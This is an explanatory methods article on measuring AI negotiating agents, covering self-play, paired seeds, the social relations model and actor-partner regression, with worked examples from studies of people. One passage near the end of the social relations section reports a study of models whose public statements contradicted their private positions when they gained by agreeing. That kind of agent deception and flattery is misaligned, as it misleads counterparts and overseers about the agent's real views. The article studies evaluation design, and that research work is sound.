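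Zhang and colleagues say they aimed for diagnostic control rather than complete realism, and the loss of realism matters for some questions. The program responds to prices and timing, not to the quality of an argument, so an agent gets little credit for being good at persuading people. The program also never breaks its own limit, so this kind of test would miss the most worrying thing about o3, which is that GPT-4.1 sold to it at a loss. A scripted counterpart is good for measuring what an agent does for its owner, but measuring what the agent does to others requires counterparts that can make mistakes.

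### One agent, many counterparts

A firm that has already chosen an agent and wants to know how it will do with human suppliers can have it negotiate once with each of 400 of them. If these suppliers are a fair sample, their average partner effect should be close to the population's. With a deal rate near 75%, the standard error is about 2.2 points. The result generalises to other suppliers because it comes from 400 different counterparts, whereas the 2,800 runs came from only eight models.

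Since each counterpart appears only once, nobody can tell whether a failed deal came from a difficult supplier, a bad match or chance. The average also does not show whether another agent would have done better. To find out, the firm could give a second agent another 400 suppliers, assigning all 800 to the two agents at random. The standard error of the difference would be about 3.1 points. Without random assignment, which online marketplaces seldom provide, the whole difference can come from which partners each agent met.

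### Self-play alone

Self-play needs no counterpart except a copy of the agent, which makes it the cheapest test to set up. The score of agent $i$ with its copy is

$$y_{ii} = m + a_i + p_i + r_{ii} + e_{ii}$$

In self-play, an agent's actor and partner effects always appear together, so no amount of self-play will separate them. The three invented agents made threats at a mean rate of 10%, with actor and partner effects of +4 and −1 percentage points for A, −2 and +3 for B, and −2 and −2 for C. If copies have no special effect on each other, the self-play threat rates are 13% for A, 11% for B and 6% for C. B's rate is nearly twice C's only because B provokes more threats from its partner, since their actor effects are equal.

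For shares of the surplus, self-play is even less informative, because the actor and partner effects cancel out and every agent averages exactly one half over both roles. For shared outcomes such as deal or no deal, the two effects are equal, so self-play measures twice the general effect, provided that $r_{ii}$ is zero. That may not hold, since some language models closed more deals with models from their own family. Self-play gives a direct answer only when the agent will be dealing with copies of itself.

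### What AI agents make possible

An evaluator of AI agents can run the same pairing a hundred times, because each session can start with no memory of the last one. Identical copies of a counterpart can also meet every agent under test at once, so no agent faces a counterpart that is more tired or experienced. Repeats add little at settings that make a model's answers nearly identical each time. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues had each model play each episode once at such a setting and relied instead on giving all the models the same cases.

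An evaluator can also reuse random numbers. A *seed* is the number that starts a random generator, and two tests with the same seed get the same sequence of random draws, such as the same price limits. If agent X and agent Y play the same $k$ cases, the variance of the average difference between their scores is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y)}{k}$$

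The covariance between two agents' outcomes is positive when cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other, and this reduces the error in the estimated difference between them. Using the same random seed for both agents doesn't make their conversations identical, because a counterpart will respond differently once the agents make different offers.

*Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces OASE, which combines stored opponents with shared seeds to test whether a change to an agent is an improvement. OASE is designed for groups of four agents that all keep revising their written strategies, where an agent may do worse after a good revision because its opponents improved in the meantime.

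In each generation, an editing model proposes four revisions of each agent's strategy. The revised and unrevised versions then each play 64 test games. In each pair of games, the two versions have the same opponents, seed and memory. The opponents come from the last eight generations and all get one fixed, neutral memory. The agent adopts a revision only if it raises the average payoff by at least 0.005. Testing every revision for four agents takes up to 4 × 4 × 64 × 2 = 2,048 games per generation.

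Zhang, Xia and colleagues tried OASE in an auction where the highest of four secret bids wins and the winner pays its bid. Pairing the games reduced the variance of the estimated improvement from 0.00111 to 0.00056, so paired games gave as precise an estimate as about twice as many unpaired ones. After 15 generations, the agents' bids were on average 0.057 away from the theoretical equilibrium, compared with 0.133 for agents that revised their strategies after each generation without testing for improvement this way. The advantage was much smaller in a game where firms choose how much to produce, with distances of 0.065 and 0.077. The four OASE agents together accepted fewer than one revision per generation, while the others accepted nearly four.

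These results don't show that the paired testing caused the improvement. Zhang, Xia and colleagues say that showing this would require comparing OASE with versions that lack the acceptance test or the pairing. The threshold for accepting a revision also looks low. If the variance of 0.00056 is for the average over all 64 pairs, the standard error is about 0.024, nearly five times the gain OASE requires, so a useless revision could easily pass by chance. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also describe a variant that raises the threshold as the standard error grows.

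Stored opponents don't learn, so the test measures how the revision does against strategies the agent has already seen, not how the other agents will respond to it.

### Faults and their signs

An evaluator can accidentally distort a pool by including near-duplicate models. Suppose agent H closes 90% of its deals with model P and 60% with each of Q and R, an average of 70%. If the evaluator adds two minor updates of P, H's average rises to 78%, although H hasn't changed. The evaluator can spot near-duplicates by looking for models whose scores rise and fall together across all counterparts. Dropping one of them and recalculating will show whether the rankings depend on it. If they do, the evaluator can give each family of models the total weight of a single model.

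Unswapped roles are easy to detect, because a table counting runs by agent and role will have empty or uneven cells. The evaluator should also count how often each agent makes the first offer, since going first can be an advantage too.

If agents carry memory from one run to the next, their scores will drift. For instance, the same pair may close 60% of its deals in the first repeat and 85% in the tenth. Starting every run in a new session prevents this, and shuffling the order of the meetings keeps any remaining drift from favouring one agent. If the agents will keep their memory in real use, the evaluator should choose the memory deliberately and give every agent under test an equivalent one, much as OASE does with its two versions.

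Counterparts can also change in the middle of a test, because the companies that provide language models update them. If an update makes a counterpart ten points easier to deal with, agent K, tested after the update, will look ten points better than an equally good agent J tested before it. Such an update usually appears as a sudden jump in every agent's scores with that counterpart on one date, with no jump in scores with other counterparts. If J and K ran on different days, though, the jump will look just like a difference between them. Where the provider allows it, the evaluator can avoid the problem by keeping the counterpart on one version. Otherwise the evaluator can alternate between J and K throughout the test, and repeat a few of the earliest pairings at the end to see whether the scores have changed.

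## Estimating agent, counterpart and pair effects with the social relations model

A completed round robin produces a table in which each row holds one agent's own scores and each column holds the scores others got when they faced that agent. From this table, the social relations model (SRM) estimates an actor effect and a partner effect for every agent and a relationship effect for every ordered pair. It also estimates how much each type of effect varies.

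Psychologists developed the model to study people. Gill and Swartz (2005), in *Bayesian Analysis of Dyadic Data*, trace the first formal statistical model for such scores to Lev and Kinder in 1957. In 1979, Warner, Kenny and Stoto proposed a version that treats the effects as random draws from a population, because scores that share a person are not independent. Kenny and Larry La Voie published the chapter "The Social Relations Model" in 1984. Kenny (2021) recalls that he and La Voie developed the model in the late 1970s and named it after a former interdisciplinary social science department at Harvard.

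The model treats each score as the sum $m + a_i + p_j + r_{ij} + e_{ij}$ and assumes that each of the last four terms averages zero across the population. Gill and Swartz's version allows three correlations: between an agent's actor effect and its own partner effect, between the two relationship effects in a pair, and between the two parties' chance errors in the same meeting. It assumes that there are no other correlations and that relationship effects have the same variance for every pair.

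Language models do not fully meet some of these assumptions. Two versions of one model are not independent draws from a population. The spread can also differ between pairs, as it did when o3 drew bad deals mostly from GPT-4.1. The formulas for the effects still work on such a table, but the variances and standard errors become less reliable.

### From a table to effects

Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* gives scores from a round robin of six people that aren't tied to any particular behaviour. Suppose each score is the number of concessions the person in the row made to the person in the column.

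| Concessions by | to A | to B | to C | to D | to E | to F | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5.4 |
| B | 2 | – | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| C | 5 | 4 | – | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4.0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | – | 2 | 5 | 4.0 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | 3 | 3.0 |
| F | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 9 | – | 5.8 |
| Column mean | 3.4 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

A made 5.4 concessions on average, 1.3 more than the grand mean of 4.1, but A's actor effect is slightly less than 1.3. A's average covers only negotiations with the other five people. Because people made few concessions to A, those five draw slightly more concessions on average than the whole group of six, which accounts for a small part of A's 5.4.

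To remove that part, write $R_i$ for the row mean of person $i$, $C_i$ for the column mean and $m$ for the grand mean. Partner effects sum to zero over the group, so the partner effects of everybody except $i$ sum to $-p_i$ and average $-p_i/(n-1)$. The same reasoning applies to actor effects in a column. Relationship effects sum to zero along each row and column, which leaves

$$R_i = m + a_i - \frac{p_i}{n-1}, \qquad C_i = m + p_i - \frac{a_i}{n-1}$$

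Solving these two equations for $a_i$ gives

$$a_i = \frac{(n-1)^2}{n(n-2)}R_i + \frac{n-1}{n(n-2)}C_i - \frac{n-1}{n-2}m$$

The partner effect has the same formula with $R_i$ and $C_i$ swapped. For a shared outcome such as deal or no deal, each agent's row and column means are equal, so the formula reduces to the one for the general effect.

With six people, the three multipliers are 25/24, 5/24 and 5/4. A's actor effect is 5.625 + 0.708 − 5.125 = 1.208, and its partner effect is 3.542 + 1.125 − 5.125 = −0.458. As a check, A's five counterparts have an average partner effect of 0.458 / 5 = 0.092, and 4.1 + 1.208 + 0.092 = 5.4.

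| Person | Actor effect | Partner effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.208 | −0.458 |
| B | −1.625 | +0.375 |
| C | −0.167 | −0.333 |
| D | −0.208 | −0.542 |
| E | −1.083 | +0.083 |
| F | +1.875 | +0.875 |

C and D have the same row mean, 4.0, but slightly different actor effects. D draws fewer concessions than C, so the absence of self-pairings raises D's row mean slightly more.

The relationship effect is what remains after subtracting the general effects. A made 4 concessions to B, but the mean, A's actor effect and B's partner effect predict 4.1 + 1.208 + 0.375 = 5.683. A's relationship effect towards B is therefore −1.683, meaning A was unusually stubborn with B. In the other direction, B made 2 concessions to A and the general effects predict 2.017, so B treated A much as it treats everyone.

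### How much people differ, and why the raw figure is too high

The variance of the six actor effects is 1.772, but Kenny points out that this figure depends on group size. The variance averages 1.894 across all possible groups of five from the same data, and 2.112 across groups of four. The people are the same throughout, so the true variance of their actor effects can't have changed.

The figure rises because each estimated actor effect contains a little of that person's relationship effects and a little chance variation. These would average out with many counterparts, but with five they only partly do. Kenny corrects for this by subtracting the part that would disappear with infinitely many counterparts.

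Finding that part takes the 30 leftovers, one for each ordered pair. For each of the 15 pairs, add the two leftovers together and also take the difference between them. In this table the squared sums total 30.4 and the squared differences total 61.33. Half of each total, divided by its degrees of freedom, gives

$$MS_{\text{sum}} = \frac{15.2}{9} = 1.689, \qquad MS_{\text{diff}} = \frac{30.67}{10} = 3.067$$

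The degrees of freedom are the number of independent pieces of information left after fitting the general effects. For $n$ people, the sums have $(n-1)(n-2)/2 - 1$ degrees of freedom and the differences have $(n-1)(n-2)/2$.

The relationship variance, which still includes chance, is the average of these two figures, $\sigma_r^2 = 2.378$. Half of the first minus the second is the relationship covariance, $\sigma_{rr} = -0.689$, which measures how far the two leftovers in a pair rise and fall together. The amount to subtract is then

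$$\frac{(n-1)\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_{rr}}{n(n-2)} = \frac{5 \times 2.378 - 0.689}{24} = 0.467$$

This brings the actor variance down from 1.772 to 1.306. Applying the same correction to the groups of four and five also gives 1.306.

The six partner effects have a raw variance of 0.306. Subtracting 0.467 gives −0.161, but a true variance cannot be negative. Kenny explains that such estimates arise when the true variance is close to zero, and that researchers usually treat them as zero. F seems to draw the most concessions, with a partner effect of +0.875, but the partner effects vary no more than the leftovers alone would make them vary. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that F makes its counterparts concede more. It also doesn't show that everyone draws the same number of concessions, since six people are far too few to establish that.

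If the partner variance is zero, the total variance is 1.306 + 2.378 = 3.684. Actor effects account for 35% of it, and relationship effects and chance together account for 65%.

### Two kinds of reciprocity

Two correlations in the model describe how agents respond to each other. *Generalized reciprocity* is the correlation between actor and partner effects across agents. If the outcome is threats, a positive value means that agents that threaten a lot also tend to receive a lot of threats. *Dyadic reciprocity* is the correlation between the two relationship effects in a pair. If it is positive, an agent that threatens one counterpart more than it usually threatens others tends to get unusually many threats back from that counterpart.

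The covariance between the two parties' scores combines the two. Nestler and colleagues derive it for judgments, and in the notation used here it is

$$\text{Cov}(y_{ij}, y_{ji}) = 2\sigma_{ap} + \sigma_{rr}$$

where $\sigma_{ap}$ is the covariance between an agent's actor and partner effects. An evaluator who finds that threats by one party go along with threats by the other therefore can't tell from that fact alone whether some agents cause trouble everywhere or some pairs get on badly.

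Dyadic reciprocity in Kenny's table is −0.689 / 2.378 = −0.29. Among the clearest examples, F made 9 concessions to E and got 3 back, and A made 7 to E and got 1 back. With 15 pairs, a correlation of −0.29 could easily be due to chance.

Generalized reciprocity can't be calculated here because its formula divides by the partner standard deviation, and the estimated partner variance is negative. The raw correlation between the two columns of effects is 0.15, but it includes the same contamination that inflated the variances. Kenny suggests calculating correlations for actor or partner effects only when those effects explain at least 10% of the total variance.

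A positive dyadic correlation in threats could come from one agent provoking and the other retaliating, from both escalating, or from a scenario that set those two agents at odds, so we cannot tell from reciprocity who started the conflict.

### Separating pair effects from chance

Kenny's table has only one score for each ordered pair, so the 2.378 includes both relationship variance and chance variation. A's unusual stubbornness with B might be a lasting feature of the pair or a one-time event. Adding people would not separate the two, because each new pair would also have only one score. Gill and Swartz count $n^2 + n + 1$ quantities in the mean and the effects of a group of $n$. A group of six has 43 such quantities but only 30 scores.

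The solution is to have the same pairs meet again. With $k$ numbering the meetings, the model becomes

$$y_{ijk} = m + a_i + p_j + r_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

The relationship effect $r_{ij}$ is the same every time a pair meets, but the chance term changes. Variation between a pair's meetings therefore measures chance, and any difference between pairs beyond what chance would produce is relationship variance.

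Suppose eight agents each sell to every other agent 50 times, and sellers make a threat in 10% of these interactions on average. Chance alone gives each pair's threat rate a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 / 50 = 0.0018, or 18 in squared percentage points. If the variance left after removing actor and partner effects is 43, subtracting 18 gives a relationship variance of 25. A typical pair's threat rate therefore differs by about 5 percentage points from what its two agents' general effects predict.

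With one run per pair, each rate would be either 0% or 100%. The residual variance would be about 900 whether or not the pairs really differed, because one yes-or-no outcome isn't enough to tell how a particular pair usually behaves.

Fifty runs of one scenario can show that two agents consistently clash in that scenario, perhaps because of its price limits. To find out whether they clash in general, the evaluator needs to run several scenarios, and can then check whether a pair's residuals in one predict its residuals in the others. Kenny counts the part of the residual that correlates across occasions, or across different measures of the same thing, as relationship variance.

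Repeating a meeting is less simple with people, because they change. Gill and Swartz reanalysed a study by Curry and Emerson (1970), in which six groups of eight previously unacquainted students in a university residence hall rated their attraction to each other on a 100-point scale in weeks 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Ratings changed most early on, especially between weeks 1 and 2. In such data, differences between repeated ratings come partly from chance and partly from friendships forming.

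Repeated runs also separate reciprocity within a single run from reciprocity that persists across runs. Suppose agent A threatens B in some runs and B always retaliates, but across all 50 runs neither threatens more than its general tendency predicts. The two agents' chance errors will be correlated within runs, reflecting how they react to each other, while their relationship effects will be near zero. If instead both agents threaten more than predicted in nearly every run, both relationship effects will be large and positive, which is a reason not to pair them.

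### Buyers, sellers and yes-or-no outcomes

An agent may negotiate differently in different roles. Suppose sellers make threats in 12% of negotiations on average and buyers in 8%, while agent X threatens in 18% of its negotiations as a seller and 6% as a buyer. Averaged over both roles, X's rate is 12% and the overall mean is 10%, which gives X a modest actor effect of +2 points. Calculated separately for each role, its actor effects are +6 points as a seller and −2 points as a buyer, so a firm that wants a purchasing agent would be wrong to reject X for being aggressive.

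The remedy is to make a separate table for each role's conduct. In the table of sellers' threats, the rows are agents as sellers and the columns are agents as buyers. The table of buyers' threats is the reverse. When every agent plays both roles, each has four general effects: its tendency to threaten as a seller, its tendency to threaten as a buyer, its effect on threats from the buyers it sells to, and its effect on threats from the sellers it buys from. The formula with the three multipliers works for both tables as long as the diagonals are empty. If the evaluator included self-play, the tables are complete and the actor effect is the row mean minus the grand mean.

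The same shortcut applies to a block design. Kenny notes that a block needs at least two members in each group, whereas a round robin needs at least four people. His example is Warner, Kenny and Stoto's study of speech, in which conversations between four men and four women form a block.

With enough runs, an evaluator can also compare an agent's effects across the two tables. If agents that threaten more as sellers also threaten more as buyers, that supports calling the tendency a disposition. If the seller and buyer effects are unrelated, it makes more sense to describe the agent's conduct separately for each role.

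Many outcomes in a negotiation are either yes or no, such as whether an agent made a threat. Kenny's guidance is that the standard model needs scores on an interval scale, like a seven-point rating, and not categories. Rates over 50 runs are close enough to such a scale if they stay well away from 0% and 100%. Otherwise the evaluator can fit the log-odds version to the counts:

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}} = m + a_i + p_j + r_{ij}$$

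Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ makes a threat when it meets $j$. If $m$ is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% rate, an agent with an actor effect of +0.5 facing a counterpart with a partner effect of +0.3 would make threats in about 20% of runs. A relationship effect of +0.4 would raise that to 27%. The equation has no separate chance term because the probability itself determines how much the results vary from run to run. Estimating the relationship effects reliably still takes several runs per pair.

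### How sure to be about an agent's effect

Standard errors are wrong if they ignore that the same agents appear repeatedly. In the example of eight agents and 50 runs per pair, each agent has 350 runs as a seller, but with only seven counterparts. If the agent does unusually badly with one counterpart, that affects 50 runs at once. A naive calculation treats all 350 runs as independent observations.

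The 0.467 from Kenny's table is the variance that leftovers add to the estimated actor effects, so the standard error of the difference between two people's actor effects is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.467}$, or 0.97. F's effect exceeds A's by only 0.67, less than one standard error. It exceeds B's by 3.5, more than three and a half standard errors, so there is little doubt that F concedes more freely than B.

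For the eight agents, the same calculation has two versions. If the question is which agent threatens less against these particular counterparts, only chance matters, and the variance of each pair's rate is 18. If the question is which would threaten less against new counterparts of the same sort, the relationship variance of 25 counts as well. Assuming no reciprocity, the standard errors for the difference between two agents are:

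| Question (invented example) | 50 runs per pair | 500 runs per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Against these counterparts | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| Against new counterparts like them | 3.5 points | 2.8 points |

Increasing the number of runs tenfold nearly settles the comparison for these counterparts but barely improves the prediction for new ones. The naive calculation also gives 2.3 and 0.7. An evaluator who used it to predict behaviour towards new suppliers from 500 runs per pair would report an error a quarter of the correct size.

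This distinction is close to the one statisticians draw between *fixed* and *random* effects. Fixed effects belong to the particular agents in the test. Random effects treat those agents as a sample from a larger population, and the main interest is how much the effects vary across that population. Kenny's work with the model focuses on variances, since psychologists rarely care how much one particular student trusts people. Someone comparing AI agents usually wants to know about a few named models that were not sampled at random, so the effects themselves matter most. A firm choosing between two purchasing agents might treat those two as fixed and the sellers they will meet as random, because it doesn't know who next year's sellers will be.

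Treating agents as random has the advantage of pulling extreme estimates towards the average, which protects against picking a winner whose lead is partly luck. In Kenny's table the ratio of corrected to raw actor variance is 1.306 / 1.772 = 0.74, so a rough best guess for F's actor effect, allowing for leftover variation, is 0.74 × 1.875 = 1.38. The same ratio explains why Nestler and colleagues warn against feeding estimated effects into a further analysis as though they were exact.

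But the variances themselves are very uncertain when there are few agents. Repeating the whole calculation with each of Kenny's six people left out in turn gives corrected actor variances from 0.65 (without E) to 2.43 (without D). An evaluator who tested six models and reported an actor variance of 1.306 would be giving a far more precise figure than the data support.

A spreadsheet can calculate the effects for a complete round robin, but dedicated software makes it easier to estimate variances and standard errors and to handle missing pairings. Nestler and colleagues describe SOREMO, an old Fortran program, and TripleR, an R package, both of which use calculations like the ones above. Neither can include measured characteristics of agents or pairs as predictors. TripleR fills in missing pairings from row and column averages, which assumes that the missing relationship effects are zero,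 so a table with many gaps will make pairings look less important than they are. Nestler and colleagues' own R package, srm, uses *maximum likelihood*, which finds the parameter values that make the observed scores most probable. It can also treat several measures, such as threats and insults, as signs of one underlying tendency.

Gill and Swartz use a Bayesian version, which starts with a rough guess at the size of the effects, called the prior, and updates it with the data. It handles missing pairs and unequal numbers of runs without special treatment, and it remains valid with few agents and few meetings. To set the prior, they noted that the students' average attraction was 78.1 on a scale that stopped at 100, and reasoned that three standard deviations should cover no more than 21.9 points. They recommend trying several values to see whether the results change, which is particularly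 sensible with half a dozen agents, because the prior can then strongly influence the estimates.

Their program can also include terms for particular types of pair. To test whether students treat members of their own sex differently, they add a term that applies only to same-sex pairs. An evaluator could add a similar term for pairs of agents from the same developer, to check whether the extra deals between related models are a general pattern or limited to one or two pairs.

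### What happened when researchers measured people

For decades, research on personality in negotiation produced little. Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer (2023), in *Negotiation*, quote a 1998 assessment that its legacy was "one of inconsistency and confusion". Most of that work tested whether a particular trait, such as extraversion, affected results. The social relations model can instead show that some negotiators consistently do better than others, even if no one knows why.

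*In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, describes a 2008 study by Elfenbein, Curhan and three colleagues. Nearly 150 MBA students negotiated with the other members of their group, using a different simulation with each one. Individual differences explained 46% of the variation in objective performance, meaning the terms the students obtained, and 19% of the variation in subjective performance, which includes their satisfaction with the result and their feelings about their counterpart.

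The 46% is large, especially because a student who did consistently well had to do so with different people and in a different simulation each time. But if each pair met only once, as the design implies, the other 54% mixes pair effects, chance, and any differences in how well a student suits each simulation. The 2008 study therefore could not show whether the negotiator or the pairing mattered more.

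A 2018 study of twins could separate pair effects from noise because the co-twins in effect repeated each pairing. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Twin peeks* (2018), the researchers recruited 124 pairs of twins at a festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. They worked with four pairs at a time, placing one twin from each pair in each of two tents. In each tent, two of the four negotiators sold fictional furniture to the other two. Negotiators won cash prizes of $1 to $20 depending on how well they did, and 5% of the negotiations ended without agreement.

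Elfenbein and colleagues attributed results to individual differences when a twin and her sister in the other tent both did well against everybody. They attributed results to the pairing when both sisters did unusually well against one opponent and that opponent's twin. They found that pairings explained more of the variation than individual differences did in economic results, but not in subjective results.

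The subjective results from 2008 and 2018 are compatible. Individual differences explained 19% of the variation in 2008, and they could still have been more than twice as important as pairings, as they were among the twins in 2018, if pairings explained less than 9.5%. The economic results are harder to reconcile. Individual differences explained 46% of the variation in 2008, so for pairings to have outweighed them, as in 2018, pairings would have had to explain more than 46 of the remaining 54 points, leaving fewer than 8 for chance and everything else. That is possible but unlikely, so some difference between the studies probably made individuals matter less in 2018.

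The difference in tasks is one possible explanation. The twins' haggling was purely fixed-sum. The 2008 exercises combined competing and shared interests, so a skilled negotiator could also do well by finding trades that suited both parties, and that skill would help against almost anyone. The participants also differed, and MBA students may vary more or less in how seriously they take a negotiation exercise than festival visitors playing for at most $20.

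Using twins could also have distorted the comparison, though probably in the opposite direction, by understating pair effects more than individual ones. Co-twins negotiate similarly but not identically. If the correlation between them were 0.8 on the relevant traits, individual differences would appear at 80% of their true size, while a pair effect that depends on both negotiators' traits would appear at only about 64%, because both twins have to stand in for their siblings. However, co-twins went through the same series of negotiations, so anything that depends on the order, such as practice or fatigue, would be repeated in both tents and could look like a pair effect unless the analysis removed it. No study has varied the task, the people and the method separately, so we can't say how much each contributed.

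In 2023, Elfenbein and colleagues moved from studying negotiation results to studying how negotiators behave. Their round robin in groups of four showed extensive actor effects, moderate partner effects and dyadic reciprocity, meaning that the two people in a negotiation behaved alike. Four is the smallest group size the model can handle, so such a study needs many groups to be strong. If each pair met only once, the reciprocity might reflect either a stable tendency of the two people to bring out the same behavior in each other or each person responding in kind within that one conversation.

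Together with the twins study, this suggests that a negotiator's conduct may be easier to predict than the price they get. A person can make the same kind of opening offer to everyone and still get different prices, because the price also depends on how the other side responds. Evaluators of AI agents therefore have a reason to estimate effects for conduct as well as results. But this evidence is about people, and language models could differ in either direction.

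Some research on language models now cites the social relations model without using it. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) draws on Kenny and La Voie's 1984 chapter to motivate the idea that what an agent says depends on its partner. The researchers had ten language models debate choices such as whether to submit a manuscript early, and recorded each agent's public statement and an off-the-record answer that the other agent never saw. When one agent had something to gain by agreeing with the other, such as future funding, its two answers conflicted about 40% of the time on average, compared with about 3% otherwise.

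When the favour lay in the past, Gemini 3.1 Pro's public and private positions disagreed 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6's disagreed 9.3% of the time. But both agents in every debate ran on the same model, so each figure is a self-play score. Gemini 3.1 Pro may give way easily in public, or it may be good at putting pressure on its counterpart, or both. Telling these apart would require a ten-by-ten block that pairs every model in the dependent role with every model in the other role. That would take 100 pairings instead of 10 and, at the same number of repeats, 7,500 debates instead of 750.

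## Testing a measured trait with the actor-partner interdependence model

The social relations model doesn't explain why some agents earn more than others. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent's cooperation score, the share of rounds in earlier games in which it cooperated, predicts results in later negotiations. The counterpart has a cooperation score too, and a cooperative counterpart may help any agent it meets. Kenny also developed the *actor-partner interdependence model* (APIM), a regression that includes both parties' scores.

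### Two slopes

The equation is

$$y_{ij} = c + a x_i + p x_j + e_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s outcome with counterpart $j$, $c$ is a constant, $x_i$ is $i$'s own trait and $x_j$ is the counterpart's. The slope $a$ is how much $i$'s outcome changes when its own trait rises by one unit and the counterpart's stays the same. The slope $p$ is the change when the counterpart's trait rises by one unit. Swapping $i$ and $j$ gives the equation for $j$'s outcome. The errors $e_{ij}$ and $e_{ji}$ can be correlated, since both parties took part in the same negotiation.

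Psychologists call $a$ and $p$ the actor effect and the partner effect. They use the same names in the social relations model, where every agent has its own $a_i$ and $p_i$. In the actor-partner interdependence model, $a$ and $p$ are single numbers that describe one trait across all agents, so "actor slope" and "partner slope" are clearer names.

Suppose the outcome is the points each party earns in a multi-issue negotiation, and all scores are standardised to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If $a$ = 0.10 and $p$ = 0.30 (invented values), an agent earns 0.10 standard deviations more when it is one standard deviation more cooperative than average, and 0.30 standard deviations more when its counterpart is.

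If the parties have distinct roles, each role gets its own equation:

$$y_B = c_B + a_B x_B + p_B x_S + e_B, \qquad y_S = c_S + a_S x_S + p_S x_B + e_S$$

Here $p_B$ is the effect of the seller's trait on the buyer's outcome. If the parties are interchangeable, nothing determines which one is "party 1", so both share one constant and one pair of slopes. Kenny's notes on the model, *Chapter 7* (2017), also suggest a version in which the slopes are equal but the constants and error variances differ. That would suit a test where sellers earn more than buyers on average but cooperation has the same effects for both.

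The model can also include an interaction term, $d x_i x_j$, which lets the effect of an agent's trait depend on the counterpart's trait. The slope on the agent's own trait becomes $a + d x_j$. With $a$ = 0.10 and $d$ = 0.20, each standard deviation of cooperativeness raises the agent's outcome by 0.30 against a counterpart one standard deviation more cooperative than average, and lowers it by 0.10 against a counterpart one standard deviation less cooperative than average.

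### What happens when the counterpart's trait is missing

An evaluator who has only the focal agent's score might regress its outcomes on that score alone. The slope from such a regression is the covariance of the outcome with $x_i$, divided by the variance of $x_i$. With standardised traits the variance is 1, and if the errors are unrelated to the traits, the equation gives

$$\text{slope} = \text{Cov}(a x_i + p x_j + e_{ij},\; x_i) = a + r p$$

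where $r$ is the correlation between the two parties' traits. If cooperative agents tend to meet cooperative counterparts and $r$ = 0.5, the slope is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25, two and a half times the true value of $a$. A firm that switched to an agent one standard deviation more cooperative would expect a gain of 0.25 but get 0.10, because its suppliers would be the same as before. If cooperative agents tended to meet uncooperative counterparts instead, with $r$ = −0.5, the slope would be −0.05, and cooperation would seem to do harm.

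Including the counterpart's trait removes this bias, but the estimates become less precise as $r$ grows. The variance of each slope estimate grows by a factor of $1/(1-r^2)$, which is 1.33 at $r$ = 0.5 and 5.3 at $r$ = 0.9. In self-play $r$ is 1, so the model can estimate only the sum of the two slopes, here 0.40.

In a complete round robin of $n$ agents, $r$ is exactly $-1/(n-1)$, since no agent meets itself. With eight agents, $r$ is −0.14, and a model that omits the counterpart's trait would give a slope of 0.057, little more than half the true value. With 200 agents, $r$ is −0.005 and the bias is negligible.

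This matters for reading *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), which reports about 120,000 round-robin negotiations between agents whose prompts came from competition entrants. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, and the regressions included the focal agent's warmth and dominance but neither trait of the counterpart. Leaving out the counterpart's traits barely affects the slopes, because each agent had about 200 negotiations with different counterparts in an event. Warm agents reached deals more often but earned fewer points in the deals they made. Their counterparts also rated themselves more satisfied. This satisfaction result is a partner slope, because the outcome belongs to the other party.

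### Shared outcomes and common causes

If the outcome is shared, such as deal or no deal, then $y_{ij} = y_{ji}$ for every pair. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$(a - p)(x_i - x_j) = e_{ji} - e_{ij}$$

The errors average zero for any values of the traits, so the left side must be zero too. If the two parties differ in the trait, this requires $a = p$. The model then reduces to $y = c + a(x_i + x_j) + e$, with one row per negotiation and the sum of the two traits as the predictor, so the evaluator can't tell whether cooperation works through the agent's own conduct or through its effect on the counterpart. If the parties have distinct roles, such as buyer and seller, the two traits can still have different slopes.

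By the same argument, a fixed-sum outcome gives $p = -a$, so the predictor is the difference between the two parties' traits. Some published results are therefore less informative than they look. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, regressed the results of disputes between a buyer and a seller over a jersey on five personality traits of each party. The data came from 248 conversations between people and from simulated conversations between language models given personalities by prompt.

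People who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotion, were less likely to accept an offer (a slope of −0.26 in log-odds), and their counterparts were more likely to (+0.27). Kwon and colleagues suggest that neurotic people hesitate to commit and that others may appease them. But usually only one party accepts the final offer, so a single tendency for the less neurotic party to be the one who accepts would produce both slopes. Every significant trait effect on accepting or walking away, for people or for models, came in a pair like this, with opposite signs.

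They also interpret two of these pairs as evidence that models leave more often when their personalities are mismatched. But opposite slopes show only which party tends to leave, so testing for mismatch would require the interaction term.

Sometimes both parties' trait scores measure something they share. Suppose two agents each rate how ambiguous their contract was, and each later files complaints about the other. Both ratings measure the same contract, so separate actor and partner slopes would split a single influence in two. Columbia Public Health's guide *Dyadic Data Analysis* names the *common-fate model* as an alternative for when an outside factor affects both parties and they don't influence each other.

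The common-fate model treats the two ratings as imperfect measures of one quantity belonging to the pair, does the same with the two outcomes, and estimates one slope between them. In standardised form that slope is approximately

$$b = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_x r_y}}$$

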